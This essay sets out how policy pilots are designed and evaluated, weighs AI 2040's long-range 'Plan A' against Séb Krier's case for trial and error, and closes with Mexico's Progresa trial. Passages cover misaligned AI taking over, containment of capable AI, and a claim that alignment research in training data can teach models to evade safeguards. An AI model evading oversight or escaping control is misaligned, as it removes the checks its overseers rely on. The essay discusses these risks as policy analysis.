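# Policy pilots, evaluation and scaling as an alternative to a fixed long-range plan for the AI transition

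## What a policy pilot is and how its results are read

A policy pilot is a policy that a government tries on a limited number of people or places, for a limited time, to learn whether to expand it. An evaluation estimates what difference the policy made compared with what would have happened without it. If the estimated effect is good enough, the government scales the policy, which means extending it to many more people or places, usually under a different organisation and budget. Governments have piloted job programmes, prison courses, home-care budgets and alternatives to prison.

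Some writers on AI policy want a fixed long-range plan that sets out the main steps, institutions and goals years ahead; AI 2040 is a detailed example. Others want governments to run pilots, testing measures on a small scale and expanding the ones that work. How far governments can rely on pilots depends a good deal on practical details, such as how long a pilot takes and how many people it needs.

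### Committing to the problem

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the classic case for pilots in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He argued that governments fail to learn from their reforms mainly for political reasons. A "trapped" administrator has promised that a reform will work and cannot risk an honest evaluation, because a bad result would be a personal defeat. An "experimental" administrator promises instead to keep working on the problem. Campbell drafted an announcement for this official to make, saying that the problem is serious, that the government will try Policy A, and that it will switch to Policy B if there is no significant improvement after five years. A failed trial does this official little damage because another policy is ready to try.

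This is a plan of a sort. It fixes the problem, the waiting period and the fallback, and leaves open which measure survives.

*Scaling up social policies*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that an evaluation with a null result costs money and wins no votes, while rivals who "have the right answers" look more decisive. Campbell understood the temptation to avoid such a result, and wrote mock advice for trapped administrators on how to make a useless policy look good. His tricks included starting in the worst year and the worst place, because things will probably improve anyway, collecting testimonials from grateful participants, and comparing people who finished the course with people who dropped out. Anyone reading a pilot's results should check for all of these.

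### The cycle

Suppose too few people in a city find work within a year of losing a job, and someone has proposed personal job coaching. A careful pilot starts from the problem, which is that too few people are back in work. Defining the problem as "too few people have a coach" would rule out other remedies. The UK government's *Test and Learn* (2026), a guide for officials, recommends writing a short problem statement that is specific enough to guide action and broad enough to allow different solutions.

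Next the city chooses a measure and checks that its staff can deliver it, which an inexpensive rehearsal can show. Britain's Ministry of Justice wanted prisoners to work a 35-hour week, and before investing heavily it tried the longer week for one week, in one workshop at one prison. Lunch came too early, there were too few escorts, and some prisoners struggled to get to medical or legal appointments without missing work. The team spent three more months on the design before testing it.

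The choice of sites and people can bias a pilot's results. If coaching is tested in job centres that volunteer, those centres probably have the keenest managers, and coaching will look more effective than it is. Campbell assumed that politicians would lobby for their own districts, so he proposed letting the lobbying decide which areas were eligible, then pairing similar areas and choosing one from each pair by public lottery. If a government plans to reach everyone eventually, it can choose who goes first by lottery and compare them with those still waiting.

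Before any results come in, the city writes down which outcome counts and what result would justify expansion. It might require that coaching raise the share of people in paid work after twelve months by at least 3 percentage points (for example, from 50% to 53%), at no more than a stated cost per job. Otherwise, it could mistake chance for success. If it checks twenty outcomes of a policy that has no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one of them to look like a success. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, calls this "fishing" and offers pre-registration as a remedy. Evaluators publish their questions, methods and sample size before they collect outcome data. They may still change the plan later, provided they document and explain the change.

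The pilot then has to run for long enough and in a stable form. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review for the UK Cabinet Office, found that government timetables often left no room for a lengthy trial. Jowell warned that ending a trial before a slow policy has had time to take effect gives a false impression of failure.

It is also hard to keep a policy stable during a pilot because people want to improve it as they go. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) presents the latest guidance as a move from "measuring what happened" to "learning how to improve in real-time". But if the coaching changes every month, nobody knows which version produced the result. The UK government deals with this by having teams adjust the design in small tests, settle it, and only then evaluate the whole, which takes longer. The prison service followed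 this order with Building Choices, a course meant to reduce reoffending. It tried out the screening tool and the group sizes in three prisons and two probation regions before the larger trial.

The government then uses the comparison to decide whether to expand the policy, change it or stop. Jowell held that a pilot which exposes a bad policy has succeeded, because it may have averted a larger failure. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that in science and innovation policy, successful experiments often never grow and failed ones do not always end. Money runs out, or people acquire an interest in keeping the experiment going. The OECD advises making trials easy to dismantle, for instance by employing staff who can move to other work.

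### Pilots, demonstrations and rollouts

Officials also use the word "pilot" for demonstrations and phased rollouts. The organisers of a demonstration already believe in the policy and want to persuade others by showing it working. In a phased rollout, the government introduces in stages a policy it has already decided on. Both can be sensible, but neither is a trial to decide whether to go ahead. Jowell found that some so-called pilots had their policy and delivery fixed from the outset, while some genuine trials had names such as "pathfinder" and "trailblazer", which raised expectations of success.

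A programme can also change from one kind of pilot into another while it runs. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, studied three English health and care programmes using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. One of them, Individual Budgets, began in 2006 as a randomised trial in thirteen local authorities. Some people were randomly chosen to receive a budget to buy their own care, and the rest received the usual services. In October of that year, while the trial was still running, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Local staff then had to prepare for the rollout while explaining to some clients why they still couldn't have a budget.

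The confusion was there from the start in the Whole System Demonstrators, which tried out remote health monitoring and safety alarms. Some local managers had applied in order to show other areas how to use the technology. The evaluators needed these managers for a randomised trial of over 6,000 people that excluded the managers' existing users. Meanwhile the health department was paying for a network that encouraged the rest of the country to consider investing in the same equipment.

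A third programme, a set of projects to keep older people out of hospital, went wrong because its purpose changed late. Its 29 local partnerships set up more than 600 different projects, which suited a search for ideas. The department then asked for a measure of overall impact when it was too late to choose control groups, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison from a general household survey.

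If nobody in charge of a programme can name a result that would make the government stop it, the programme is probably a demonstration or a rollout, even if it is called a pilot. A rollout can still yield a sound estimate of a policy's effect if places receive it in random order, but the estimate arrives after the government has decided to adopt the policy.

### Comparing like with like

Counting how many coached people find jobs is a poor measure of coaching's effect, because some of them would have found jobs anyway. A randomised trial assigns the policy by chance. The city draws lots among 2,000 applicants to choose 1,000 who get a coach. The other 1,000, the control group, get the usual service, and their results show what would have happened without coaching. The draw spreads energetic, ill and well-connected people roughly evenly across both groups, along with traits nobody recorded.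 If the groups' employment rates later differ by more than luck would produce, the difference is due to the coaching. The count has to include everyone assigned a coach, even those who never turned up. If it left them out, the difference would partly reflect the persistence of the people who stayed.

Evaluators sometimes can't choose pilot sites at random, because a law covers a whole state or a minister has already picked the towns. They then compare the pilot sites with similar places. Suppose employment among jobseekers rises from 48% to 53% in the towns with coaching, and from 48% to 50% in similar towns without it. The estimated effect is 5 minus 2, or 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that employment would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns without the coaching, which nobody can fully check.

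Campbell's own example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths reached a record in 1955, the governor ordered severe penalties, and deaths fell from 324 to 284. The governor claimed 40 lives saved. Campbell pointed out that deaths had fluctuated for years and that the governor had acted after an extreme year. An extreme year tends to be followed by a milder one whatever anyone does, which is called regression to the mean. Deaths also fell in four comparable states. But over the next three years Connecticut's death rate fell faster than theirs, which persuaded Campbell that the crackdown had done some good, though the governor had no grounds for claiming it had saved 40 lives.

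A poorly matched comparison can be worse than no comparison. In Sheffield, 27 parents signed up for a literacy programme after staff demonstrated its activities at play sessions, compared with two in another area. Nobody had matched the areas, so the gap could reflect the demonstrations or differences between the neighbourhoods. The UK government rightly treats the result as only a sign of early promise.

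### Reading a gap of three points

A year after the draw, 53% of the coached group and 50% of the control group have work. Some or all of that gap could be luck. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the city could repeat the draw many times.

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. The threshold here is 4.4 points, so the three-point gap is not significant. If coaching had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 18 times in 100.

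The evaluators would report "no significant effect" because the 95% confidence interval, the usual range of effects that fit the data, runs from about −1.4 to +7.4 points and so includes zero. Coaching might do slight harm, nothing, or a great deal of good, though many readers would take the result to mean that it does not work. A 3-point gain would matter if it were real, since it would mean 3,000 more people in work among 100,000 jobseekers.

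The trial was too small. Its statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, was only about 27% for a true gain of 3 points. To reach the customary 80%, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350 people

so a planner would want about 4,400 in each. The 1.96 comes from the significance rule and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Because the effect is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the sample: a gain of 1.5 points calls for more than 17,000 people per group.

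A null result from a large trial is much more informative. If each group had 4,400 people and both ended with the same employment rate, the confidence interval would run from about -2 to +2 points, and the city could reasonably rule out a 3-point gain. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. With 1,000 people per group, only gaps above 4.4 points are statistically significant, so if the true gain is 3 points, every significant gain overstates it by nearly half or more. This is one reason effects often shrink after promising early results.

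The UK government advises higher statistical power when a policy is expensive, could do harm or creates irreversible changes. Randomising whole towns instead of individuals also increases the number of people needed, because people in one town are affected by the same employers and chance events. Campbell noted that many small units are better for statistical analysis, but the result is easier to apply when the units match how a government will run the policy.

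### From the pilot to everyone else

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. Even a flawless trial can lack it. Strict rules for delivery make the comparison cleaner but the pilot less like ordinary service. The Scottish Executive took this problem seriously when it considered court orders that send drug users to treatment. Jowell recounts that pilots in England and Wales had already gone well, but Scotland ran its own in Glasgow and Fife and found gaps in local treatment facilities. Campbell wanted governments to go further and, after the pilot ended, keep evaluating a reform everywhere they introduced it.

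Repeating a small trial elsewhere does not reveal market-wide effects, which are changes in wages, prices, taxes or other people's chances that appear only when a policy is large. If a coached applicant gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone outside the trial, the trial's results will show one more person in work, but total employment in the city will be unchanged. If every jobseeker had a coach, the advantage might disappear, unless coaching also filled vacancies that would have stayed empty.

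A small pilot also can't show the effects of funding a policy for everyone. A German basic income pilot paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and cost €5.2 million. Brookings estimates that paying every adult in Germany the same amount would cost almost €1 trillion a year. The taxes or spending cuts needed to fund this would change how people work and what they earn. To study those changes, a government has to rely on economic models or pay for a pilot large enough to affect a whole local economy.

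## The dispute over AI 2040: a detailed plan or trial and error

The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors call the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", and they don't expect governments to follow it. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers (Hamamoto, 2026), five of the six authors gave odds of 3% to 15% that Plan A happens and 25% to 50% that AI companies race ahead at nearly full speed.

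Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it is worth publishing anyway, because governments that mean to react to events still need to know what they are aiming for. He thinks almost nobody can describe what success with AI would look like. He wants voters to treat the plan as a minimum standard. If a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good as the plan's.

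### What happens in the plan

The turning point comes in 2029, when the US president proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal relies on things each can check. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make and which sit in data centres too big to hide. Companies declare their chips, each country inspects the other's data centres, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

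Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on model capabilities, which both countries raise together. Nearly all AI research becomes public, though what customers do with AI stays private. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency and expects it to help outsiders spot dangerous methods and to help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Regulators ban the most dangerous research and steer companies towards using more compute instead of inventing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm.

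In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Researchers spend the next few years using these AIs, under close supervision, to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits and a careful move towards superintelligence begins. By then people have handed over so much to AI systems that they could no longer shut them all down.

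Meanwhile, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Companies pay for permits to use compute and robots, and the fees fund a citizen's dividend. Hamamoto puts the dividend at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. Astral Codex Ten had earlier put it at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Neither set of numbers is solid enough to rely on, because both come from an economic model that *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up list of open questions, calls "relatively scrappy".

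### How much of it is fixed

A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the scenario as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". Many readers couldn't tell which details the authors wanted governments to adopt, like the binding terms of a treaty, and which were there only because a story needs dates and details. The follow-up list clarifies some of this, and later statements clarify more.

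| Part of the plan | In the scenario | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of training | January 2030 | The pause could last until governments are confident that nobody can steal the models |
| Public research | Nearly everything | A version with filtered disclosure might be easier to agree |
| Brake on progress | Mainly limits on new algorithms | Governments could mainly limit compute instead |
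| Limits on robots | Tradable permits | Nobody has found a good unit for counting robots |
| Limits on AI persuasion | A heavy tax | Nobody has written a workable standard |
| Superintelligence | 2040 | Alexander says the date suits the story, and would wait until 2100 if necessary |
| Order of steps | International deal first | Since August 2026 the authors have said that domestic rules may come first |

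AI 2040's dates are flexible, but its structure is much less so. China and the United States have to locate almost all the world's AI chips, halt training and agree on a ceiling before anyone knows how well the arrangement works. They can't try it on a tenth of the chips, because companies could carry on training with the other nine-tenths. They could test parts of it. For example, engineers could fit the monitoring devices in one data centre and see whether inspectors catch a concealed training run, much as Britain's prison service tried its longer working week in a single workshop. But a successful test would give little evidence of whether the two governments would keep the deal for ten years.

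The governments also have limited time. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two. First, arms-control deals tend to collapse. The Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years, and Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026. Second, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could use them to build dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university-sized computer might be enough to build it.

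It is therefore fair to call the plan's opening move fixed, but not its dates, and even the opening move has changed a little. Hamamoto describes proposals from August 2026 in which the AI Futures Project would start with American companies alone. The government might pause improvements to the most capable models for a time, or allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It might also require them to spend, say, 70% of their compute on serving customers. One government could adopt any of these for a year, look at the results and drop it, so this version leaves far more room for trial and error than the one in the story.

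### Krier's objection

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. His words are taken from *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project, the group he was criticising, quotes his nine objections at length and answers each. An independent summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, gives the same main point, that Krier finds a multi-year plan with central authority over compute and research too heavy-handed for experimentation.

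He does not object to preparation. He contrasts the strategies governments usually draft, which keep many options open, with a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He says such a guide might work for a narrow question, but for something as large as AI and the economy it ends up resembling central planning.

He argues, roughly, that nobody can know in advance what governing advanced AI will require, and that societies find out by trying things. An authority that decides which research may proceed and how much compute may exist will, in his view, prevent many of these attempts. He thinks most mistakes can be corrected, but that a narrow set of risks, such as those in biosecurity, calls for precautions.

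### What anyone can know in advance

Krier distrusts scenarios because they lock in assumptions and because their detail makes them feel more coherent than they are. He sees AI 2040 as basing drastic policies on many disputed assumptions, "like a highly leveraged bet". He doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, or that robots will replace nearly all labour so soon after AI learns to do the tasks.

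The reply compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings. The planners knew events would depart from the plan, but they could never have coordinated the invasion without one. The authors also say that writing the story out helped them catch errors. Ideas that had seemed good separately contradicted each other, and the authors had to choose between them.

That is a decent answer to the charge of false coherence, but a consistent story can still be very unlikely. If a plan depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Defenders of the plan therefore have to argue that it doesn't need every step to succeed, as Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, does. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him as saying that partial or lower-quality versions would still do good, and that verification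 and strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far".

The best evidence for Krier on this point comes from Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-making organisation. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), Watney recalls that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers mostly agreed that developers should train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now that developers should leave this research out, because it can teach a model how to evade the safeguards it describes. A government that had written the old consensus into a long-range plan would now be requiring companies to do something that many experts consider dangerous.

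### Learning by building

Krier points out that researchers know far more about AI models than they did a few years ago because they kept building them. He thinks the world would be in a far worse place if developers had paused at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The authors agree, so their plan has companies keep building up to roughly the most capable AI that people can still control, and only then pause. They say Krier has the matter backwards, because Plan A gives governments and researchers about ten extra years to study AI and try out different rules, and lets academics and the public see evidence that would otherwise stay inside the companies. A supporter's post, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this openness as the main way regulators would decide what to restrict.

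Both sides rely on trials, so both face the problem of external validity, because a safeguard that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. AI 2040 itself predicts that this will happen eventually. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the guarded data centres could contain AIs as capable as top human experts but not a superintelligence. Ten years of successful containment would therefore leave the step to superintelligence largely untested. Under Krier's approach, developers would reach that step with the same gap in their evidence and probably with less time to notice it.

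### Whether central control crowds out experiments

Krier describes a "cadre of elites" who would decide which research directions to permit and cap the world's compute and robots. He fears that such powers would outlast their purpose, and says the worst horrors have come more often from states than from commerce. He thinks Plan A's inspection system can detect a country breaking the deal but does little to stop a government from abusing it. He also finds it naive to expect the Chinese state to let the public watch its regulators.

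The authors deny proposing a central planner. Private companies would continue to work on alignment in their own ways, subject to low minimum standards set by regulators, and the public could check the evidence behind every ban. They also argue that the US government already has most of the powers that worry Krier, since the president can commandeer a company's output under emergency law or block its exports. One reader objected that a president who tries this faces a heavy political backlash and may lose in court, which makes these powers different from a permanent system. An author conceded in the same discussion that Plan A would involve governments more than they are involved today, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to do harm. Fears of a state watching every laptop are easier to dismiss, because the plan mainly covers specialised chips that cost around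 $40,000 each, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.

The plan would prevent many attempts to invent better algorithms. AI 2040 says that weakening the commercial incentive for these is deliberate. Companies could still compare many approaches to safety, and governments would have time to revise their rules. But governments would have more trouble learning whether the central rule was a good one. If the United States and China raise the ceiling on the same day and everyone else follows, no country is left to serve as a control group. Krier asks for several competing institutions instead of a single global regime, mainly as a safeguard against concentrated power, but this would also make it possible to compare results.

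### Which mistakes people can correct

AI 2040's strongest reply is that if companies race, developers will have at most a few months to try out alignment strategies before they have to trust their AIs with the work. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that could take over from humans. Hamamoto reports Lifland's medians as about one year in a race and about six years under Plan A. Lifland also put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% in a race and 72% under Plan A. These figures are only judgments, and he has little confidence in their exact values. But the gap in time matters even if it is half as large, because testing a policy can take years. Donald Campbell's ideal administrator, for example, waited five years before giving up on a first policy.

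Krier thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap is unlikely. AI 2040 doesn't predict one either. It predicts a smooth acceleration over months or years, which could still be over before an ordinary policy trial produced results.

Plan A could also fail in ways that nobody could reverse. Krier's example is a state that acquires the tools of deep repression and keeps them. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, worries about the chips that would pile up while governments held algorithms back. Windfall Trust reports that he calls them "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed, companies could use them all at once, and AI would then advance much faster than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A partly addresses this by having each country place its data centres where its rival could easily seize them, so that breaking the deal would mean losing the chips. The AI Futures Project does not call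 its plan safe. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A.

Krier's preference for trial and error needs more support than he gives it. He exempts biosecurity from trial and error because mistakes there can be catastrophic. AI 2040 takes the same view of AI that could escape human control. To rebut it, Krier would have to explain why such AI doesn't also belong on his list of exceptions.

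### The charge of misrepresentation

The reply opens with a list of what it calls false representations, and some of the complaints are fair. Krier quoted the authors' remark that the world has no "central planner with authority to regulate AI worldwide" and wrote that they saw this as a fundamental problem, but they had mentioned it as a limit the plan must work within. They also say plainly that they do not want to nationalise the AI companies. Krier, however, had written "de facto" nationalisation, and one reader thought the phrase reasonable for a plan with this much state control.

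Other items on the list are ordinary disagreements. The authors say that Plan A is "extremely iterative" and that Krier's complaint about trial and error is the exact opposite of the truth. A reader pointed out that both sides could be partly right, because mandatory transparency may give officials more room to adjust their policies later but is a very big change to make at the start. The reader also asked which quotations were misrepresentations and which were disagreements. An author answered that all were misleading to varying degrees and declined to sort them.

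The authors were not entirely fair to Krier either. They concluded that he was in practice advocating something like Plan D, their name for an almost unrestrained race. Yet he had written that carefully designed regulation can be effective and desirable, and that governments could demand a lot of transparency from AI companies.

### Is the real disagreement about superintelligence?

In the discussion under the reply, one of the authors wrote that nearly everything depends on whether superintelligence "is real or not". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees the wider debate similarly. Zvi quotes him as saying that he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would move closer to the authors if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he isn't confident of either.

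This is a doubtful description of Krier. He expected people to ask whether he believed in superintelligence, and replied that the question missed the point. He disputes that very capable AI must come as a single entity with drives of its own. He has held this view since at least September 2025, when he wrote in a post quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025) that the picture of AIs as a separate species was "not impossible" but that he had become much less certain of it, and that "agents can still be tools". He does expect AI to change the economy more slowly than the authors do, and how soon AI will transform society matters a great deal to how long a trial can run. But a person could accept the authors' dates and still share Krier's fear of what governments would do with control over compute.

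Buterin suggests that the two sides agree now on a set of triggers, without first settling the question. These are measurable conditions that would bring a prepared policy into effect, and his examples include unemployment above 25% and "super-pandemics". If enough of them occurred within an agreed period, the critics would become much more open to a slowdown. Each side could sign because each would expect to be proved right. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would honour it, since people have passed many supposed red lines in AI with little thought. Another weakness is that Buterin's examples are harms, and some would occur too late to serve as warnings.

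### Watney and von Neumann

Watney expects getting AI right to be a "chaotic, iterative process" in which institutions keep revising their decisions as the facts change. He takes his title from *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay by the mathematician John von Neumann about nuclear weapons and the control of climate. Von Neumann recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" after rejecting the grand solutions. He argued that governments could not ban dangerous technologies, because the useful and harmful uses were too closely connected, and could not count on abolishing war, because the resolve for peace after 1918 had lasted only twenty years.

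Watney thinks the following decades proved von Neumann right. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, agreed on test bans and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and installed a hotline between Moscow and Washington. They also made serious mistakes. They took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban tests in the atmosphere, and by Watney's account they made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation. On at least two occasions, he adds, avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgment of a single Soviet officer. This counts against the method, because if either officer had chosen differently, nobody would now cite the nuclear age as a success for small steps. Von Neumann's phrase also requires the decisions to be correct, whereas trial and error assumes that many of them will be wrong.

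Watney warns that governments may not have "the luxury of a decade of iterative trial-and-error" and may need to learn as much in a few years. He would therefore spend money now on institutions that can notice changes and act on them. For example, about $84 million a year would pay for a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for assessing AI. He would also consider giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting each pursue it differently, in effect a pilot of institutions. He cites *Radical Optionality*, which proposes that governments build up their ability to make important decisions later instead of relying on one forecast.

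He also wants experts to draft and check laws before anyone is ready to pass them. Major policy changes tend to come in bursts after a shock. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, and the United States created NASA within a year of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. A law passed after a shock usually covers the whole country at once, so officials have to run any small trials beforehand, while few people are interested. A detailed plan is therefore more useful than Krier allows, if governments treat it as one of several drafts prepared in advance.

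### Popper, Lindblom and their critics

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He favoured "piecemeal" reformers, who change one institution at a time, over "utopian" ones, who rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He argued that when a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, so the government cannot learn from its mistakes. Sweeping reforms also hurt many people, whose complaints are the best evidence of what has gone wrong, but a government committed to its blueprint will be tempted to silence them. Popper did not object to blueprints for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance. He would probably have approved of Plan A's purpose, which is to prevent a great evil, but worried about how much the plan changes at once.

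A serious objection is that some reforms help only in combination. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when an economy has several faults, correcting one can make things worse. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river. It restricts output to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the pollution, prices fall, output rises and the river may get dirtier. Plan A used the same kind of reasoning when it put the deal with China first, since an American slowdown on its own might give China the lead. The same team's proposals of August 2026 rest on a different guess, that an American slowdown would also slow China by leaving it fewer advanced models and algorithms to copy.

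Krier says societies have always muddled through, a phrase that comes from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Lindblom argued that officials cannot follow the textbook method of ranking all their goals and comparing every possible policy. In practice they compare a few options that differ slightly from the current policy, choose one, and adjust it when the results disappoint. People with different goals can often agree on the next step, and each interest group watches for harms that the others overlook. In Lindblom's account, officials learn from the results of earlier steps and don't need a control group.

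Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied in 1964 that this works only under certain conditions. The results of present policy have to be tolerable, so that small improvements are enough. The problems and the tools for dealing with them have to stay much the same from year to year. Pensions and road safety usually meet these conditions. AI meets them only if it changes slowly enough for experience with one step to guide the next. If Lifland's estimate of a single year between automated programming and AI capable of taking over is roughly right, officials would be adjusting last year's rules to fit systems that had already been replaced.

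## Mexico's Progresa: a pilot that became a national programme

Progresa was a Mexican programme that, unlike a guaranteed income, paid cash to poor mothers only if their children attended school and the family went for regular health checks. The government launched it in 1997 for 300,000 rural families. By the end of 2005 it covered 5 million families, almost 24% of the population, according to a history by its main designer, Santiago Levy (Brookings, 2006). The government renamed it Oportunidades in 2002 and later Prospera, and more than 60 countries set up similar programmes.

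Progresa had already grown more than sevenfold by the time the evaluators' main results came out, although economists often cite it as a policy that grew because a trial showed it worked. The evidence probably did more to help the programme survive than to get it started.

### From Campeche to 506 villages

Mexico's currency collapsed in December 1994, and the economy shrank by 7% the following year. The government was running fifteen food subsidy programmes. More than half of the money went on cheap bread and tortillas in the cities, while nearly 60% of poor rural families got no food support, according to figures from Levy, then a deputy finance minister, reported in *Effects of Anti-Poverty Programs on Electoral Behavior* (De La O Torres, 2007). Levy wanted to replace the subsidies with cash for poor rural families.

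In 1995 Levy tried out parts of the idea in the southern state of Campeche. De La O Torres, who interviewed him, explains that the state was far from Mexico City and from his critics. The pilot helped him answer the objection that paying some families and not their neighbours would divide communities. But because Levy wanted evidence to support a larger programme and had picked a place where few sceptics would look, the pilot was closer to a demonstration than to a fair test.

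The randomised trial came later, as part of the national programme. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Impact of PROGRESA on Health in Mexico* that the government could not start in all 50,000 eligible communities at once for budgetary and administrative reasons. Since some villages had to wait anyway, officials could choose at random which ones. They selected 506 villages for the evaluation and randomly assigned 320 of them to start in 1998. The other 186 joined in 2000 and served as the control group until then. Evaluators call this design a random phase-in. The trial covered more than 24,000 households, and the comparison lasted 18 months.

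The government hired the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), based in Washington, to run the evaluation. Behrman (2007), in *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study*, asked people involved why they had chosen a foreign institute. Most said it would look independent of Mexican politics. They avoided the World Bank because its loans to Mexico were a sensitive subject and people would have suspected it of promoting an agenda. Levy later said that IFPRI was free to do what it wanted with the results, which was "a bit risky".

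One of Behrman's interviewees remembered heavy pressure to start payments before the first survey, which would have left no record of how the villages compared before the programme began. Another remembered continuous political pressure to admit the control villages to the programme early.

Strictly speaking, Progresa was a rollout that included a randomised trial, because the government expanded the programme beyond the trial areas without waiting for the results. It had grown to about 2.3 million households by the end of 2000, and Levy dates the publication of the first set of impact evaluations to the second half of that year.

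### What the trial found

The clearest gains came at the end of primary school, when many rural children dropped out. Early studies, summarised in *Rolling Back Progresa* (Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl, 2025), found that the share who went on to middle school rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for boys and 7 to 9 points for girls. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the share working outside the home fell by 3 to 5 points for boys and 2 points for girls. The programme had little effect on enrolment in primary school, which most children already attended.

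Health also improved. *An Experiment in Incentive-Based Welfare*, a study based on the randomised villages, found that families made more preventive visits to public clinics and had fewer hospital stays, which suggests that fewer people became seriously ill. Beneficiaries over 50 spent 22% fewer days in bed than similar people outside the programme, according to the Center for Global Development's *Improving the Health of the Poor in Mexico*. *The Impact of PROGRESA on Food Consumption*, by John Hoddinott and Emmanuel Skoufias (2004), estimated that by November 1999 beneficiary households were getting 6.4% more calories than comparable households in the control villages.

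Researchers have since tested so many hypotheses on the Progresa data that some false positives were inevitable. According to a World Bank blog post on a 2017 review of this research, more than 100 papers had tested at least 787 hypotheses. When the reviewers corrected for the number of tests, the effects on health and education held up, but some claims about gender relations and family size became doubtful.

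The trial also left open whether the conditions mattered. Every village in the programme got the cash and the conditions together, and J-PAL reports that only 1% of households ever lost a payment for failing to meet the conditions. Perhaps the cash alone would have produced much of the effect.

### The long run

In a random phase-in, the control group eventually gets the policy, which limits later comparisons. After 2000, researchers could compare only villages that had started early with those that had started about 18 months later. Behrman and two colleagues found no gain in mathematics or Spanish scores in 2003, but by then the early villages were ahead by only about 0.2 years of schooling, probably too little to show up in a test.

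In *Education, Income and Mobility*, Araujo and Macours (2021) followed up the original sample after twenty years. Among children born around the start of the programme, those from villages that started early had completed 0.3 to 0.4 more years of school than those from villages that started later. The gain was 0.2 to 0.3 years for children who were finishing primary school when the programme began, though it was not statistically significant for the boys in that group. These small gains come from a small difference in exposure to the programme.

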